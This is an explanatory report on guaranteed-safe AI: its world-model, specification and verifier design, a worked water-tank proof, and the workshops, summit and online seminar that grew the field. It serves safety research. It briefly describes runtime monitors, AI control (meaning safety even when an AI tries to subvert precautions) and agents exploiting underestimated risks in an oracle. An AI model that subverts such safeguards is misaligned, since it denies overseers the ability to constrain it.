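# Workshops, newsletters and other community infrastructure of guaranteed-safe AI

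## What guaranteed-safe AI is, and what a research community would need

Guaranteed-safe AI (GSAI) is a family of approaches to AI safety that aim to give an AI system a quantitative guarantee of safe behaviour, backed by evidence that outsiders can check. The name comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues. Most safety work on AI models relies instead on testing, in which evaluators look for examples of unsafe behaviour and developers then patch them. Supporters of GSAI think testing is worthwhile but insufficient, because nobody can try every input or foresee every setting in which a system will run. They want powerful AI to meet standards like those for aircraft and nuclear power plants.

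Supporters of this idea set up much of what a research field usually has: in-person meetings, a monthly online seminar, a newsletter, a mailing list, conference sessions and, later, a hackathon and a fellowship. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put public money into Safeguarded AI, its own research programme on quantitative safety guarantees. It is unclear whether all this produced a lasting research community or a small network that didn't grow.

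### World model, specification and verifier

A GSAI system has three parts besides the AI itself. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model.

Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, two of the position paper's co-authors, explained how the AI fits into this arrangement in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The AI that proposes actions can be anything, including a large neural network that nobody understands. The verifier uses the world model to work out what a proposed action would do, and the action goes ahead only if the chance of breaking the specification falls below a set threshold. Ammann and Goldhaber want society,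 rather than a single research team, to choose both the specification and the threshold.

### A worked example: the water tank

Water tanks are a common example in verification research. *Modeling and Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems with Hybrid Active Objects* (2019) includes one whose water level starts at 5 and must stay between 3 and 10. The example here uses those figures and adds a simplified valve.

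In the world model, a controller reads the level once a minute and opens or shuts an inlet valve. The level rises by between 0 and 0.5 units a minute when the valve is open and falls by between 0 and 0.5 when it is shut. The safety specification is that the level x satisfies 3 ≤ x ≤ 10 at all times. The controller must shut the valve whenever it reads more than 9.5 and open it whenever it reads less than 3.5. At readings in between, the valve may be open or shut.

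To prove this, suppose the level is within bounds at one reading. If it is above 9.5, the valve shuts and the level cannot rise before the next reading. If it is 9.5 or lower, it can rise by at most 0.5, so it cannot exceed 10. The same reasoning applies to the lower bound. So a level that is within bounds at one reading stays within them until the next, and since it starts at 5, it never leaves them. In general, if the level can change by at most r units a minute and the controller reads it every T minutes, the upper threshold h must satisfy h + rT ≤ 10.

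In the middle band, where the controller has a free choice, an AI system such as a neural network could run the valve, for example to save electricity. The guarantee would still hold as long as a simple checker enforced the two rules at the edges. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies this method to motorway driving. KeYmaera X is a program for proving properties of systems that combine software with physical motion. The researchers first prove that a whole set of permitted control decisions is safe, then use that proof to derive a condition that a monitor can test while a neural network drives the car. One small example in the paper uses another form of the tank's inequality. Its condition is p + Tv > 0, which means a new velocity v is acceptable only if the position p will still be positive after T seconds at that velocity.

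Now suppose that the real pipe is wider than the engineer thought, and the level can rise by 0.8 a minute. At 9.4 the controller may leave the valve open, and a minute later the level is 10.2 and the tank has overflowed. The tank overflowed because the world model was wrong, even though every step of the proof was correct. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) states the general rule that a safety proof applies to the physical system only to the extent that the model is adequate. *HyPLC* (2019) encountered this problem on a water-treatment testbed with two tanks. Without limits on time and flow rate, the pump could drain the first tank while protecting the second from running low, and could also make the second overflow. The researchers had to change the controller's thresholds before they could complete the proof.

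An obvious remedy is to make the model more cautious, and supporters of GSAI rely heavily on this. Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model must be sound but need not be exact. The range "between 0 and 0.5" is sound if the true rate always stays within it. But a model that is too cautious can rule out every controller. In the tank example, if the engineer allows for any rate up to 3.6 units a minute, the controller must shut the valve above 6.4 and open it below 6.6, so at 6.5 it has to do both. Once the allowed rate exceeds 3.5 units a minute, no controller can pass the verifier.

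The second remedy is to watch the system as it runs. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a monitor that sits between the controller and the machinery, compares what happens with what the model allows, and switches to a safe fallback when the two don't match. In the tank, the monitor would detect the wide pipe within the first minute of filling, at a level of 5.8. But it would react too late if a valve worked for a year and then failed for the first time at a level of 9.4.

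The proof also assumed that the controller reads the level correctly, but real gauges are noisy. *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2023) considers several draining tanks with noisy sensors and a single water supply that can fill only one tank at a time. The answer is now the probability that a tank will neither run dry nor overflow within a given period, rather than the yes or no of the simple tank. GSAI allows guarantees of this kind. Ammann distinguishes three grades: an outright proof that something never happens; a proven bound, such as a chance of at most 1% that a component exceeds 15°C; and, weakest, a proof that an estimate would converge on a correct bound if the computation ran for long enough.

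The main dispute about the approach is how far it extends beyond tanks. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules for proofs, and that no system could collect enough data about the starting conditions. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose guarantee covered the internal correctness of the onboard software but not the landing. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some of the biological proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann concedes that the guarantees concern a model, but replies that bounds do not require complete data, that monitors catch some errors, and that AI should make model-building much faster.

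*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that one cannot infer a world model's safety from its predictive accuracy, because errors also enter through observation, memory, planning and execution. Unlike a biology laboratory, the tank is an easy case, because it has one variable and everyone agrees on what an overflow is.

### Formal methods and proof assistants

The tank's proof is short. For real software and hardware, engineers use formal methods, which are techniques for specifying a system mathematically and proving that it meets the specification. The proving part is called formal verification. Many of these proofs are too long and tedious for a person to check reliably, so people write them in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks each step.

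A proof can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check, which explains much of the appeal of formal methods for AI safety. If an untrusted AI produces a proof, people only need to trust the checker and to have asked for a proof of the right thing. The checker can be small. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point out that the one for Metamath, one of the older proof systems, is only 300 lines of Python.

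The labour required has long been the obstacle to formal verification. Human experts verified seL4, the core of an operating system, but Tegmark and Omohundro call the effort "gargantuan". One way to reduce the labour is to prove parts separately. *Parallel Composition and Modular Verification of Computer Controlled Systems* (2019) verifies two water-level controllers one at a time, shows that they do not interfere with each other and that their assumptions are compatible, and then uses a general theorem to prove that the pair is safe. The other way is to have AI write the proofs.

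### From "provably safe" to "guaranteed safe"

In September 2023, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a researcher at Beneficial AI Research in Palo Alto, published a paper on that second route. The text is as uncompromising as its title, "Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible.

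Tegmark and Omohundro's plan starts with AI discovering useful algorithms. AI then rewrites these as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification. Finally, an industry standard would require hardware that runs only such code. Humans would still write the specifications, with help from AI. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that the powerful systems in use would generally not be neural networks, whose workings they thought too messy to verify. They illustrated the plan with a terrorist who wants to make a virus. The design software, the graphics chips, the DNA synthesiser and the delivery drone would each require a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any stage. In his talk *Provably Safe AI* that December, Tegmark (2023) said he meant "provable" in the strong sense that harm is impossible under the laws of physics.

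Few researchers with related ideas would have accepted that. According to Goldhaber's account on The Cognitive Revolution, several senior researchers, including Tegmark, Dalrymple and the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, realised at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 that their separate agendas were converging. Their methods still differed. Dalrymple was working on a mathematical language in which experts could write world models by hand with AI tools, while Bengio wanted machine learning to approximate Bayesian reasoning over many possible world models, none of them certain. Work like Bengio's naturally produces a bound on a probability, so "provably safe", in Tegmark's sense, would have excluded it. The position paper of May 2024, which grew out of a series of workshops, therefore defined a family of approaches by its three components and its quantitative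 guarantees, and let each component vary in rigour. Tegmark and Omohundro's programme became one member of that family.

The wider name also made recruiting easier. Quinn Dougherty, who started a newsletter on the subject that summer, had spent years telling people that formal verification was not the answer to AI safety. In *July 2024 Welcome Edition*, Dougherty (2024) explains that this scepticism was aimed at the strong version, in which one writes alignment into a specification and proves the implementation correct, whereas in GSAI safety was a matter of degree. The name soon spread beyond its authors. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites the position paper and lists "guaranteed safety by design" as a research area that includes verified program synthesis, world models with formal guarantees, and building systems from verified parts. The drawback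 is that such a broad label can also cover much work by people who don't know the term.

### Why the field would need its own meeting places

Building the tank system would take people from several fields. A control engineer would write the equations for the water. Someone from probabilistic programming, the field that writes statistical models as computer programs, would handle the noisy gauge, and a formal-verification specialist would write the proof. If the controller were a powerful AI, an alignment researcher would want to know what it might do inside the permitted band and whether the specification had left out some way of causing harm.

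These people rarely meet through their work. Verification researchers publish at conferences such as Computer Aided Verification, control theorists at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, and much alignment work appears on internet forums that neither group reads. Young verification researchers get jobs by producing theorems and tools that others within the field admire, and a half-finished specification of harm for an AI system is unlikely to help. The groups also think about problems differently. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for world models that a system learns from experience and that people can also analyse formally. It still has to argue that reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and the automatic construction of controllers from logical specifications need not be in conflict.

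A separate community may not be the solution. Most of the tank studies described above came out before anyone had coined the term GSAI, and verification researchers were able to produce them through existing channels. But those channels did not give the four groups the common goal of providing guarantees for AI systems far more capable than a valve controller, or a reason to pursue it together. A GSAI community is worth having only if it provides both.

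### Five tests

A seminar and a funding programme fail in different ways, so no single measure suits every case. The five tests below are original to this report.

1. Continuity when an organiser is absent. One energetic person can run a good newsletter for years, and it can end in the month that person changes jobs. To pass, an activity must have gone on under someone else, or at least have had a working handover.
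2. Participants beyond the founders, who are the authors of the position paper and the staff of the organisations that set the activities up. Numbers need care here. Registration for an event (an RSVP) is always a separate figure from live attendance, which is lower, and a subscriber is not a contributor.
3. Money from more than one source. A field with a single funder lasts as long as that funder's interest.
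4. Joint research, meaning finished work by people from different organisations whom the network brought together. A paper that merely fits the definition of GSAI does not count, or the tank studies of 2019 would.
5. Survival of the shared aim or name. Either will do. A group that drops the label and keeps pursuing checkable guarantees for AI has survived, while a label that lives on over unrelated work has not.

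No single activity could pass all five tests, and a weekend hackathon should not have to show continuity. Joint research is the most important test, because a well-funded newsletter with a deputy editor could pass the other four without changing what anyone in the field works on.

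## Dedicated in-person meetings, 2022 to 2025

Between October 2022 and March 2025, four meetings in the San Francisco Bay Area were devoted to provable or guaranteed AI safety. Their organisers wanted, in turn, a government grant programme, a joint paper, better tools for writing proofs, and a plan for the whole field.

### A bid for government money, October 2022

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on "provably safe and beneficial" AI on 7–9 October 2022, 19 months before the position paper introduced the term GSAI. CHAI's director, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, later signed that paper. The US National Science Foundation covered the workshop's costs with a $93,856 award and described the topic as full of potential but "very sparsely visited" by engineers and computer scientists.

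The workshop was part of NSF's Convergence Accelerator, a programme for research with practical uses. The programme pays for workshops that propose topics, picks a few of the topics, and then invites teams to compete for grants. On its web page for participants, *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshop*, CHAI told them that their job was to write a research roadmap, rather than present recent results as at a usual meeting. NSF would read their final report alongside one from a sister workshop on the ethical design of AI, and then decide whether to create a grant programme of up to $40 million over three years, more than 400 times the cost of the workshop.

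*Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) reports 51 attendees from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. Many worked in AI, formal methods, programming languages, control theory or safety engineering, and others came from philosophy, health care, defence, media and law. Because few knew each other's subjects, the workshop began with four one-hour introductions. Russell spoke on AI safety in general, Sanjit Seshia on formal methods for software and physical machines, Vikash Mansinghka on probabilistic programming, and Gillian Hadfield on policy and regulation. Apart from policy, these are the specialities that the water tank would need. The groups that GSAI later hoped to bring together had therefore already met at this weekend workshop.

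Participants also gave ten-minute talks and split into small groups for sessions of up to two hours. CHAI suggested questions for these groups, including whether anyone could build artificial general intelligence from transparent parts with exact meanings instead of from neural networks, and what demonstration projects researchers could attempt over the next few years. Another question was what it would take to secure the world's computers so that unsafe AI systems could not run on them. A year later, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed doing this with hardware that runs only proof-carrying code.

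The bid failed. NSF's 2023 call for proposals had three tracks, on fair access to water, chemical sensors, and engineering designs that imitate nature. NSF also passed over the track that the ethics workshop had recommended. In its announcement, it credited the workshops behind the winning topics but did not explain why it rejected the others. NSF wanted tools that teams could soon put to use. The field was probably a poor fit, because its researchers were still asking what their first demonstrations might be. The workshop also came at an unlucky time, less than two months before ChatGPT came out and made AI safety a subject of general debate.

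NSF returned to the subject with a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania on 26 February 2025. Rajeev Alur, a verification researcher there, organised it, and *Science of Safe AI* (2025) is its report. Neither Alur nor any of the four discussion leaders had signed the GSAI position paper. The GSAI summit took place in San Francisco ten days later with different organisers, although the two groups that met had much in common.

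### The workshop behind the position paper, spring 2024

FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, incubates AI safety agendas that are too large for a single academic and of little interest to companies. Ben Goldhaber ran its co-working space from mid-2023 to early 2025. He saw an opportunity in the convergence of agendas at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He told The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI hoped to work out how the agendas overlapped and differed, because a clearer understanding might draw more people into the field. Goldhaber and Nora Ammann coordinated the work.

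FAR.AI dates its *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop* to 19 April 2024 and describes the position paper as its result. The authors submitted the paper three weeks later, on 10 May, and revised it on 17 May. Three weeks is very little time for 17 people at 13 institutions to agree on definitions, write a long paper and approve the text, but Goldhaber mentions a series of workshops for creating the paper. The April meeting was therefore probably a late one in that series, where the authors worked from an existing draft or at least an outline.

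The series cannot have started much earlier than the winter. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), a round-up of the organisation's year, covers its workshops and includes none on guaranteed safety. The exact April date is uncertain because FAR.AI's dates are not always exact. The round-up is dated 1 December but describes a workshop of 10–11 December in the past tense, and FAR.AI's list of events gives a weekly seminar the single date of 1 January 2024. An error of a few days would not change the order of events, in which Bletchley was followed by several months of drafting meetings and then the paper.

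Little else about the workshop is public. FAR.AI's event page names no speakers, programme committee or sponsor, and the recordings it promises are missing. The best guide to who mattered is the list of authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*:

- Three authors were at MIT: Max Tegmark, Joshua Tenenbaum and Tan Zhi-Xuan.
- Russell and Seshia were at Berkeley, and Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate at Oxford.
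- Five more were at other universities and academic institutes: Yoshua Bengio (Mila, in Montreal), Clark Barrett (Stanford), Joseph Halpern (Cornell), Jeannette Wing (Columbia) and Ding Zhao (Carnegie Mellon).
- The remaining five were David Dalrymple (ARIA), Steve Omohundro (Beneficial AI Research), Christian Szegedy (xAI), Goldhaber (FAR.AI) and Ammann (PIBBSS, a research initiative that brings other disciplines into AI safety).

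Skalse and Dalrymple did most of the drafting, according to Goldhaber. Twelve of the 17 authors were academics, many of them very senior. Szegedy was the only author at a company that trains frontier models. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic turned down an offer of co-authorship. He supported the research as part of a wider portfolio, but thought the paper was too enthusiastic about formal verification and too dismissive of other methods.

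Of the four meetings, this one has the clearest result, since everything that later used the GSAI label depends on the paper.

### Proof scaling, December 2024

Quinn Dougherty, who wrote the GSAI newsletter, advertised the next meeting on 8 October 2024 in the online chat for users of the proof assistant Lean. In *Proof Scaling Meeting in Berkeley* (2024), Dougherty invited readers to fill in a form but warned that this did not guarantee a place. On 15 November, three weeks before the event, Dougherty told the GSAI mailing list that there was room for more people.

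The Proof Scaling Meeting, planned for 20 to 40 people, took place in Berkeley on 5–6 December. "Proof scaling" means using machine learning to produce formal proofs in much larger quantities. The Beneficial AI Foundation and Near AI sponsored the meeting. The foundation funds technical AI safety research through its own staff, university partnerships and fellowships. Near AI came from the blockchain business and was the only sponsor of any of the four meetings from outside government and AI safety.

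The first day opened with a one-minute slot for each person who was hiring, followed by nine talks. Tegmark gave the opening keynote, on how proof scaling could make AI safer, and Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at Berkeley, gave the closing one. Most of the talks in between were about tools and benchmarks. Leni Aniva presented Pantograph, which lets AI programs operate Lean, and Aidan Swope presented LeanDojo, a toolkit for training models to write Lean proofs. Elliot Glazer spoke on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Jason Gross talked about using knowledge of a neural network's inner workings to prove things about its performance. The second day had nothing scheduled except meals.

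Dougherty and Ronak Mehta presented FVAPPS, a benchmark of 4,712 programming tasks. They started with puzzles like those in job interviews, where programs are checked on a few test cases. They turned the tests into general theorems and left out the proofs, so that an AI must write a program and then prove that it works on every input. On 406 theorems from 100 of the tasks, the 2024 versions of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini proved 30% and 18%, respectively.

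The most useful talk for judging GSAI's prospects was by Mike Dodds, a principal scientist at Galois, a company of about 110 people that does contract research on software security and reliability. In *Proofs in the Wild*, Dodds (2024) guessed that US industry had fewer than 1,000 engineers who worked mainly on proofs. Each of their methods had a serious limitation. Automatic analysis could scan millions of lines of code, but only for particular kinds of bug, and it missed some. Model checking was exhaustive but could handle only small things, such as a processor's arithmetic unit. Proofs by hand could establish deep properties of an operating system, but they were enormously expensive, and every later change to the system was just as expensive. Most possible projects were not worth the money.

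Dodds expected AI to change this quickly for proofs. Graduate students had done much of the search for proofs, and an AI could take their place with almost no change to the tools. A proof checker reliably distinguishes valid proofs from invalid ones, so an AI can also learn from its feedback. Dodds thought that AI systems might eventually add proofs to an operating system as large as Linux.

Dodds was far less hopeful about specifications and world models. He ranked systems by how hard they were to specify, from cryptographic algorithms and operating systems, through document formats, nuclear reactors and web browsers, to an AI tool for synthesising chemicals and finally a general chatbot. Industry had real examples of specifications for only the two easiest. Galois had tried to specify a document format, the third on the list, and failed. Its researchers wrote a formal definition of PDF,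 tested it on millions of cases and worked closely with the PDF Association, but the definition still differed from the programs that read PDFs and could not be used to decide which of their quirks were bugs.

The top of the scale is hard because its requirements are difficult to specify and model. To prove that an operating system never lets data flow from a high security level to a low one, an engineer labels the data, models each operation in logic, and proves that each operation respects the labels. Proving that the chemistry tool will not produce chemicals that harm humans would require a probabilistic model of chemistry and human biology, a definition of "harm" that reflects law and custom, and a theory of what people could make by combining harmless products. Probabilistic programming might help, but Dodds considered it very immature and questioned whether reasoning from probabilities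 holds up against someone trying to defeat it. After more than 50 years of work on things that are easy to specify, there were almost no tools for the rest. For GSAI, Dodds saw a wide gap between the plausible cases and "science fiction", and said it was unclear whether anyone was making progress.

The programme had the same imbalance, with nearly all the talks about the verifier, one of GSAI's three components. That was natural for a meeting on proof scaling, and it helps explain why people with no attachment to GSAI came. A Lean programmer can spend two days on better proof tools without having a view on whether anyone will ever specify harm. There is no public record of a joint paper or plan from the meeting, although Dougherty and Mehta's benchmark came out two months later.

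### The summit of March 2025

Three months later, the Guaranteed Safe AI Summit took place in San Francisco on 8–9 March 2025. Ammann and Goldhaber organised it with Evan Miyazono, who had spoken at the December meeting and runs Atlas Computing, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for writing formal specifications. By then, Ammann worked on ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and Goldhaber had moved to the Future of Life Foundation. The Beneficial AI Foundation paid again, and FutureHouse, a nonprofit that develops AI for scientific research, provided the venue.

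The organisers wanted researchers, funders and people from industry to identify the bottlenecks in GSAI and advance the field. They divided the two days between talks, structured small-group discussions, and free time to start collaborations. The nine listed speakers were Bengio, Russell, Tegmark, Song, Omohundro, Barrett, Dalrymple, Seshia and Luke Ong, a computer scientist who works on programming language theory. The organisers did not publish an attendance figure, and there is no public list of the bottlenecks identified at the meeting. Such a list would have been valuable because Dodds had said three months earlier that specification needed urgent experiments.

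The organisers said they were looking into another event in the autumn because attendees were interested. It almost certainly never happened. The summit's website still said they were looking into it in May 2026, more than a year later. The website directs people who want to join the effort to a mailing list, which had no thread announcing a second summit by 17 September 2025. By then, the organiser of the online seminar was already advertising the October session.

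No later meeting seems to have taken the summit's place. FAR.AI's *Past Events*, which runs to July 2026, lists no second workshop on guaranteed safety. The closest is a May 2026 workshop on the assurance and verification of AI development, which FAR.AI held with the Center for AI Safety alongside a computer security conference. That workshop drew on hardware security and cryptography and covered infrastructure for secure and verifiable AI, with no mention of world models or safety specifications. Some broader events still included GSAI, such as CHAI's June 2025 workshop, which had a session on robustness and guaranteed safety.

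FAR.AI's list also includes a recurring conference for a young speciality, AI control, which studies how to stay safe even if an AI system is trying to subvert the precautions. The conference, ControlConf, took place in London in March 2025, the same month as the GSAI summit, and again in Berkeley in April 2026. A conference on technical ideas for AI policy also ran for a second year. A general lack of money or interest in AI safety therefore does not explain why the GSAI summit had no follow-up.

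### A committed core or a closed circle

Seven of the summit's nine speakers had signed the position paper. The exceptions were Song and Ong, and Song had already given a keynote in December. The other meetings seem to have had a rather different mix of speakers.

| Meeting | Attendance | Named speakers | Signatories of the position paper among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF workshop, October 2022 | 51 | 4 (introductory talks only) | 2 |
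| FAR.AI workshop, April 2024 | not published | none | unknown |
| Proof Scaling Meeting, December 2024 | 20–40 planned | 10 | 1 |
| Guaranteed Safe AI Summit, March 2025 | not published | 9 | 7 |

On a favourable reading, GSAI had a committed core. Ten months after the position paper was published, seven of its 17 authors gave talks at a weekend meeting and two others organised it, whereas famous signatories of position papers often do nothing more about the subject. Russell and Seshia had been introducing newcomers to these ideas since 2022. The speakers had competing agendas to promote, and Tegmark and Bengio disagreed about what a guarantee was, but the group would have had little reason to keep meeting if its members had shared only a label.

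The summit's listed speakers would overlap heavily with the paper's authors even if most attendees had been newcomers, because organisers put their best-known guests on a website and the paper's authors included many of the best-known people in the field. Whether outsiders could get in matters more, and the December meeting and the summit differed in this. Dougherty recruited publicly for the December meeting, on a forum for Lean users and on the GSAI mailing list, and nine of the ten speakers were not signatories. The summit's organisers probably invited people privately, since no thread title on that mailing list mentions the summit, before or after the event. Of December's ten speakers, Tegmark and Song spoke again at the summit and Miyazono helped to organise it. The other seven, including the people who had built most of the tools and benchmarks, were not among its listed speakers, though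 some may have attended.

The funding also suggests a small circle. In *January-February 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dougherty (2025) thought that the leading AI companies worked on proof scaling for fun, for show or to improve their products, without any particular vision. Dougherty named ARIA and the Beneficial AI Foundation as funders that did have one, and jokingly placed the foundation in the "FLI Extended Cinematic Universe", a reference to the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. The summit therefore depended on a sponsor close to one of its speakers, and one of its organisers worked for ARIA, the other main funder. Such ties are common in a new field and need not be improper, but they meant that few people outside the circle had a stake in whether the summit happened again.

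On balance, GSAI had a real core group, but its members were more committed to the idea than to building a community around it. They were mostly senior academics who would come to a meeting if someone else arranged it. Goldhaber, Ammann, Miyazono and Dougherty organised the meetings alongside other work, and when none of them held an event in autumn 2025, nobody else did. The group was not closed on principle, since the December meeting had admitted almost anyone with relevant skills. But that meeting attracted people by offering a narrower subject than GSAI, and few of the newcomers later had a visible role at the summit.

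## The monthly online seminar

No summit followed the one in March 2025, but people interested in GSAI could still meet online. Orpheus Lummis, who organises AI safety events in Montréal, started a seminar on the subject in April 2024 and was still running it in mid-2026. Lummis founded Horizon Omega, the small Canadian nonprofit that runs the series. The nonprofit at first ran its events under the name Horizon Events.

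According to *Speaker recommendations for the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars* (Lummis, 2025), each session lasts an hour, half for the talk and half for discussion, and usually takes place at 1 p.m. Eastern time on the second Thursday of the month. Participants meet on Zoom, and the recording goes on YouTube. Anyone can register, and researchers can put themselves forward as speakers, which makes the seminar much easier to enter than the summit. In *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2025*, Lummis (2025) circulated a speaker application form that took five minutes.

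The seminar is slightly older than the term GSAI. Horizon Events announced it on 21 March 2024 as the Provable AI Safety Seminars, and the first session was on 11 April, a month before the position paper came out. It was part of ProvablySafe.ai, a project for which Horizon Omega also planned a wiki, a discussion platform and introductory calls for newcomers. Steve Omohundro gave the May talk and took the strict view implied by the seminar's original name. In *Provable AI Safety* (2024), he presented the laws of physics and mathematical proof as the only two guaranteed principles for constraining powerful AI.

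The organisers renamed the seminar within weeks of the position paper. They explained in *Announcing the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars* (2024) that the new name better reflected their intention to discuss a broad area of research.

### What the speakers presented

The seminar has covered the world model, the safety specification and the verifier, whereas nearly all the talks at the Proof Scaling Meeting of December 2024 were about the verifier.

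Yoshua Bengio's November 2024 talk, *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, was about the world model. A Bayesian oracle is an AI that only answers questions. It weights many theories of how the world works by how well each fits the data, then reports the probability of an answer, written P(answer | question, data). Such a system might be safer than an agent with goals. Bengio asked what could go wrong even if the probabilities were perfect.

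One danger is that the correct theory has very little weight. Suppose that 99% of the weight is on theories that give a proposed action a 0.01% chance of causing harm, and 1% is on a theory that makes the chance 90%. The weighted average is about 0.9%, so the action would pass a 1% threshold even if the minority theory is true and the real risk is 90%.

Bengio proposed using a conservative bound on the probability of harm. One way to get such a bound is to use the most pessimistic theory that the data still leave plausible, instead of the average. In the example, the bound would be 90%, and the action would not go ahead. This caution has a drawback, as it did with the water tank. If very unlikely theories count as plausible, the bound will rule out almost any action, because one of those theories will predict harm. If the standard for plausibility is too strict, the bound may leave out the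 true theory.

In practice, a neural network would have to approximate the probabilities. Bengio asked whether training could create loopholes, cases where the network underestimates the risk of harm. Loopholes would matter a great deal if an agent used the oracle to choose its actions, because a search for the best action could easily select one whose risk the network had underestimated.

A month later, Louis Jaburi, an independent researcher, spoke about proving properties of a neural network itself. His talk, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, shared its title with a paper by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights, which algorithm it has learned. The paper uses this knowledge to prove that a small network, trained to pick the largest number from a short list, gets at least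 a certain share of its answers right.

The obvious proof runs the network on every possible list. For lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, that takes about 16.8 million runs, and the same approach would be hopeless for a large language model. If a researcher finds that the network attends most to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to, the proof, in simplified form, needs only two tables of 64 × 64 entries, one for the attention and one for the copying. This shorter proof gives a weaker result because it has to assume that the worst cases in the two tables occur together.

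Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and compared the length of each proof with the strength of its guarantee. They also checked that the proofs carried over to networks trained from 151 different random starting points. For proofs of the same kind, a better understanding of the network gave stronger guarantees. The main obstacle to using this method on larger networks was that any explanation of a network leaves small errors, which add up. Proofs of this type concern only accuracy on a task, so a GSAI system would still need a world model and a specification of harm.

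In May 2026, Gagandeep Singh of the University of Illinois gave a talk on much larger models. He presented methods for certifying that a language model writes secure code, and for certifying the risk of catastrophic answers in conversation. According to the abstract in Lummis (2026), *GSAI Seminar May 2026*, many researchers dismiss formal verification as too rigid or too hard to scale for frontier AI, and rely on benchmarks and simulated attacks instead.

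One of the talk's three papers introduces a verifier called BEAVER. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and BEAVER follows the possible continuations and adds up their probabilities. Suppose that 70% of the probability is on finished answers that meet a requirement, 5% is on answers that break it, and the verifier has not yet explored the other 25%. The chance of meeting the requirement must then be between 70% and 95%, and more exploration narrows the range. Testing a random sample of answers could not guarantee such a range, because the sample might be unrepresentative by chance.

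The paper on conversations instead gives a statistical guarantee for a set of possible conversations that the researchers define, so it doesn't cover users who behave in other ways. Singh's methods are therefore more practical than Jaburi's, but they certify what a model writes, whereas the position paper proposed guarantees about effects on the world.

Other speakers addressed the specification, the component Mike Dodds had found so hard. In *Using PDDL Planning to Ensure Safety in LLM-based Agents*, Agustín Martinez Suñé had a language model translate ordinary instructions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. A conventional planning program then enforced the safety constraints, even under deliberate attack in his experiments, but the method still needs a correct translation. In *Engineering Rational Cooperative AI via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, Tan Zhi-Xuan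 presented a system that infers people's goals from their actions, which could help when nobody has written the goals down.

Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at CHAI, considered an agent that has to learn in a world where some mistakes are permanent. Most learning algorithms with guarantees try everything, which is unacceptable if one of the options is fatal. Plaut's agent can instead ask a mentor for help and apply the answer to similar situations, according to Lummis (2025) in *GSAI Seminar December 2025*. Both the number of questions and the agent's total shortfall in reward grow more slowly than its running time, so it asks less and less often and its average shortfall approaches zero.

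Two talks in spring 2026 would have suited a verification conference. In one, Theodore Ehrenborg presented two tests of how well language models write verified software. The larger test has more than 12,500 tasks. Lummis (2026) reports in *GSAI Seminar March 2026* that the models' success rate was 27% in Lean, and 44% and 82% in two other verification systems, Verus and Dafny. The smaller test uses a real cryptography library, in which a single function can take a human expert days to verify. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, reproduced 17 of 65 Lean proofs.

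Samuel Teuber, a doctoral student in Karlsruhe, gave the talk most similar to the water tank example. Lummis (2026), in *GSAI Seminar April 2026*, describes a method that starts with a proven set of safe control decisions, as in the motorway example, and then proves that the neural network's decisions stay within that set. This proof is completed in advance and holds for unlimited time, so the network doesn't need the monitor that the car needed while driving. Teuber applied the method to a standard aircraft collision-avoidance test case. The proof succeeded in some scenarios, and in unsafe ones the method listed every region where the network could fail.

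### Registrations and listeners

*Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2024 review* (Lummis, 2024) reports about 490 registrations for eight talks, or 61 per talk. Horizon Omega's *HΩ 2025 Review* reports 249 registrations for six talks in 2025, or about 42 per talk. The fall is larger per session, because the first 2024 session had two talks. The 2024 average was 70 registrations per session, and the 2025 average was about 40% lower.

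Event pages on Luma, the website that handles registration, give figures for nine of the sessions.

| Session | Speaker | Signed the position paper | Registrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Steve Omohundro | yes | 68 |
| November 2024 | Yoshua Bengio | yes | 98 |
| December 2024 | Louis Jaburi | no | 41 |
| January 2025 | Agustín Martinez Suñé | no | 44 |
| July 2025 | Tan Zhi-Xuan | yes | 61 |
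| November 2025 | Clark Barrett | yes | 53 (before the event) |
| March 2026 | Theodore Ehrenborg | no | 52 |
| April 2026 | Samuel Teuber | no | 24 |
| May 2026 | Gagandeep Singh | no | 54 |

Luma lists these people as having attended past events, but the numbers are almost certainly sign-ups. In its request for 2026 funding, Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars put live participation at only 15–25 people.

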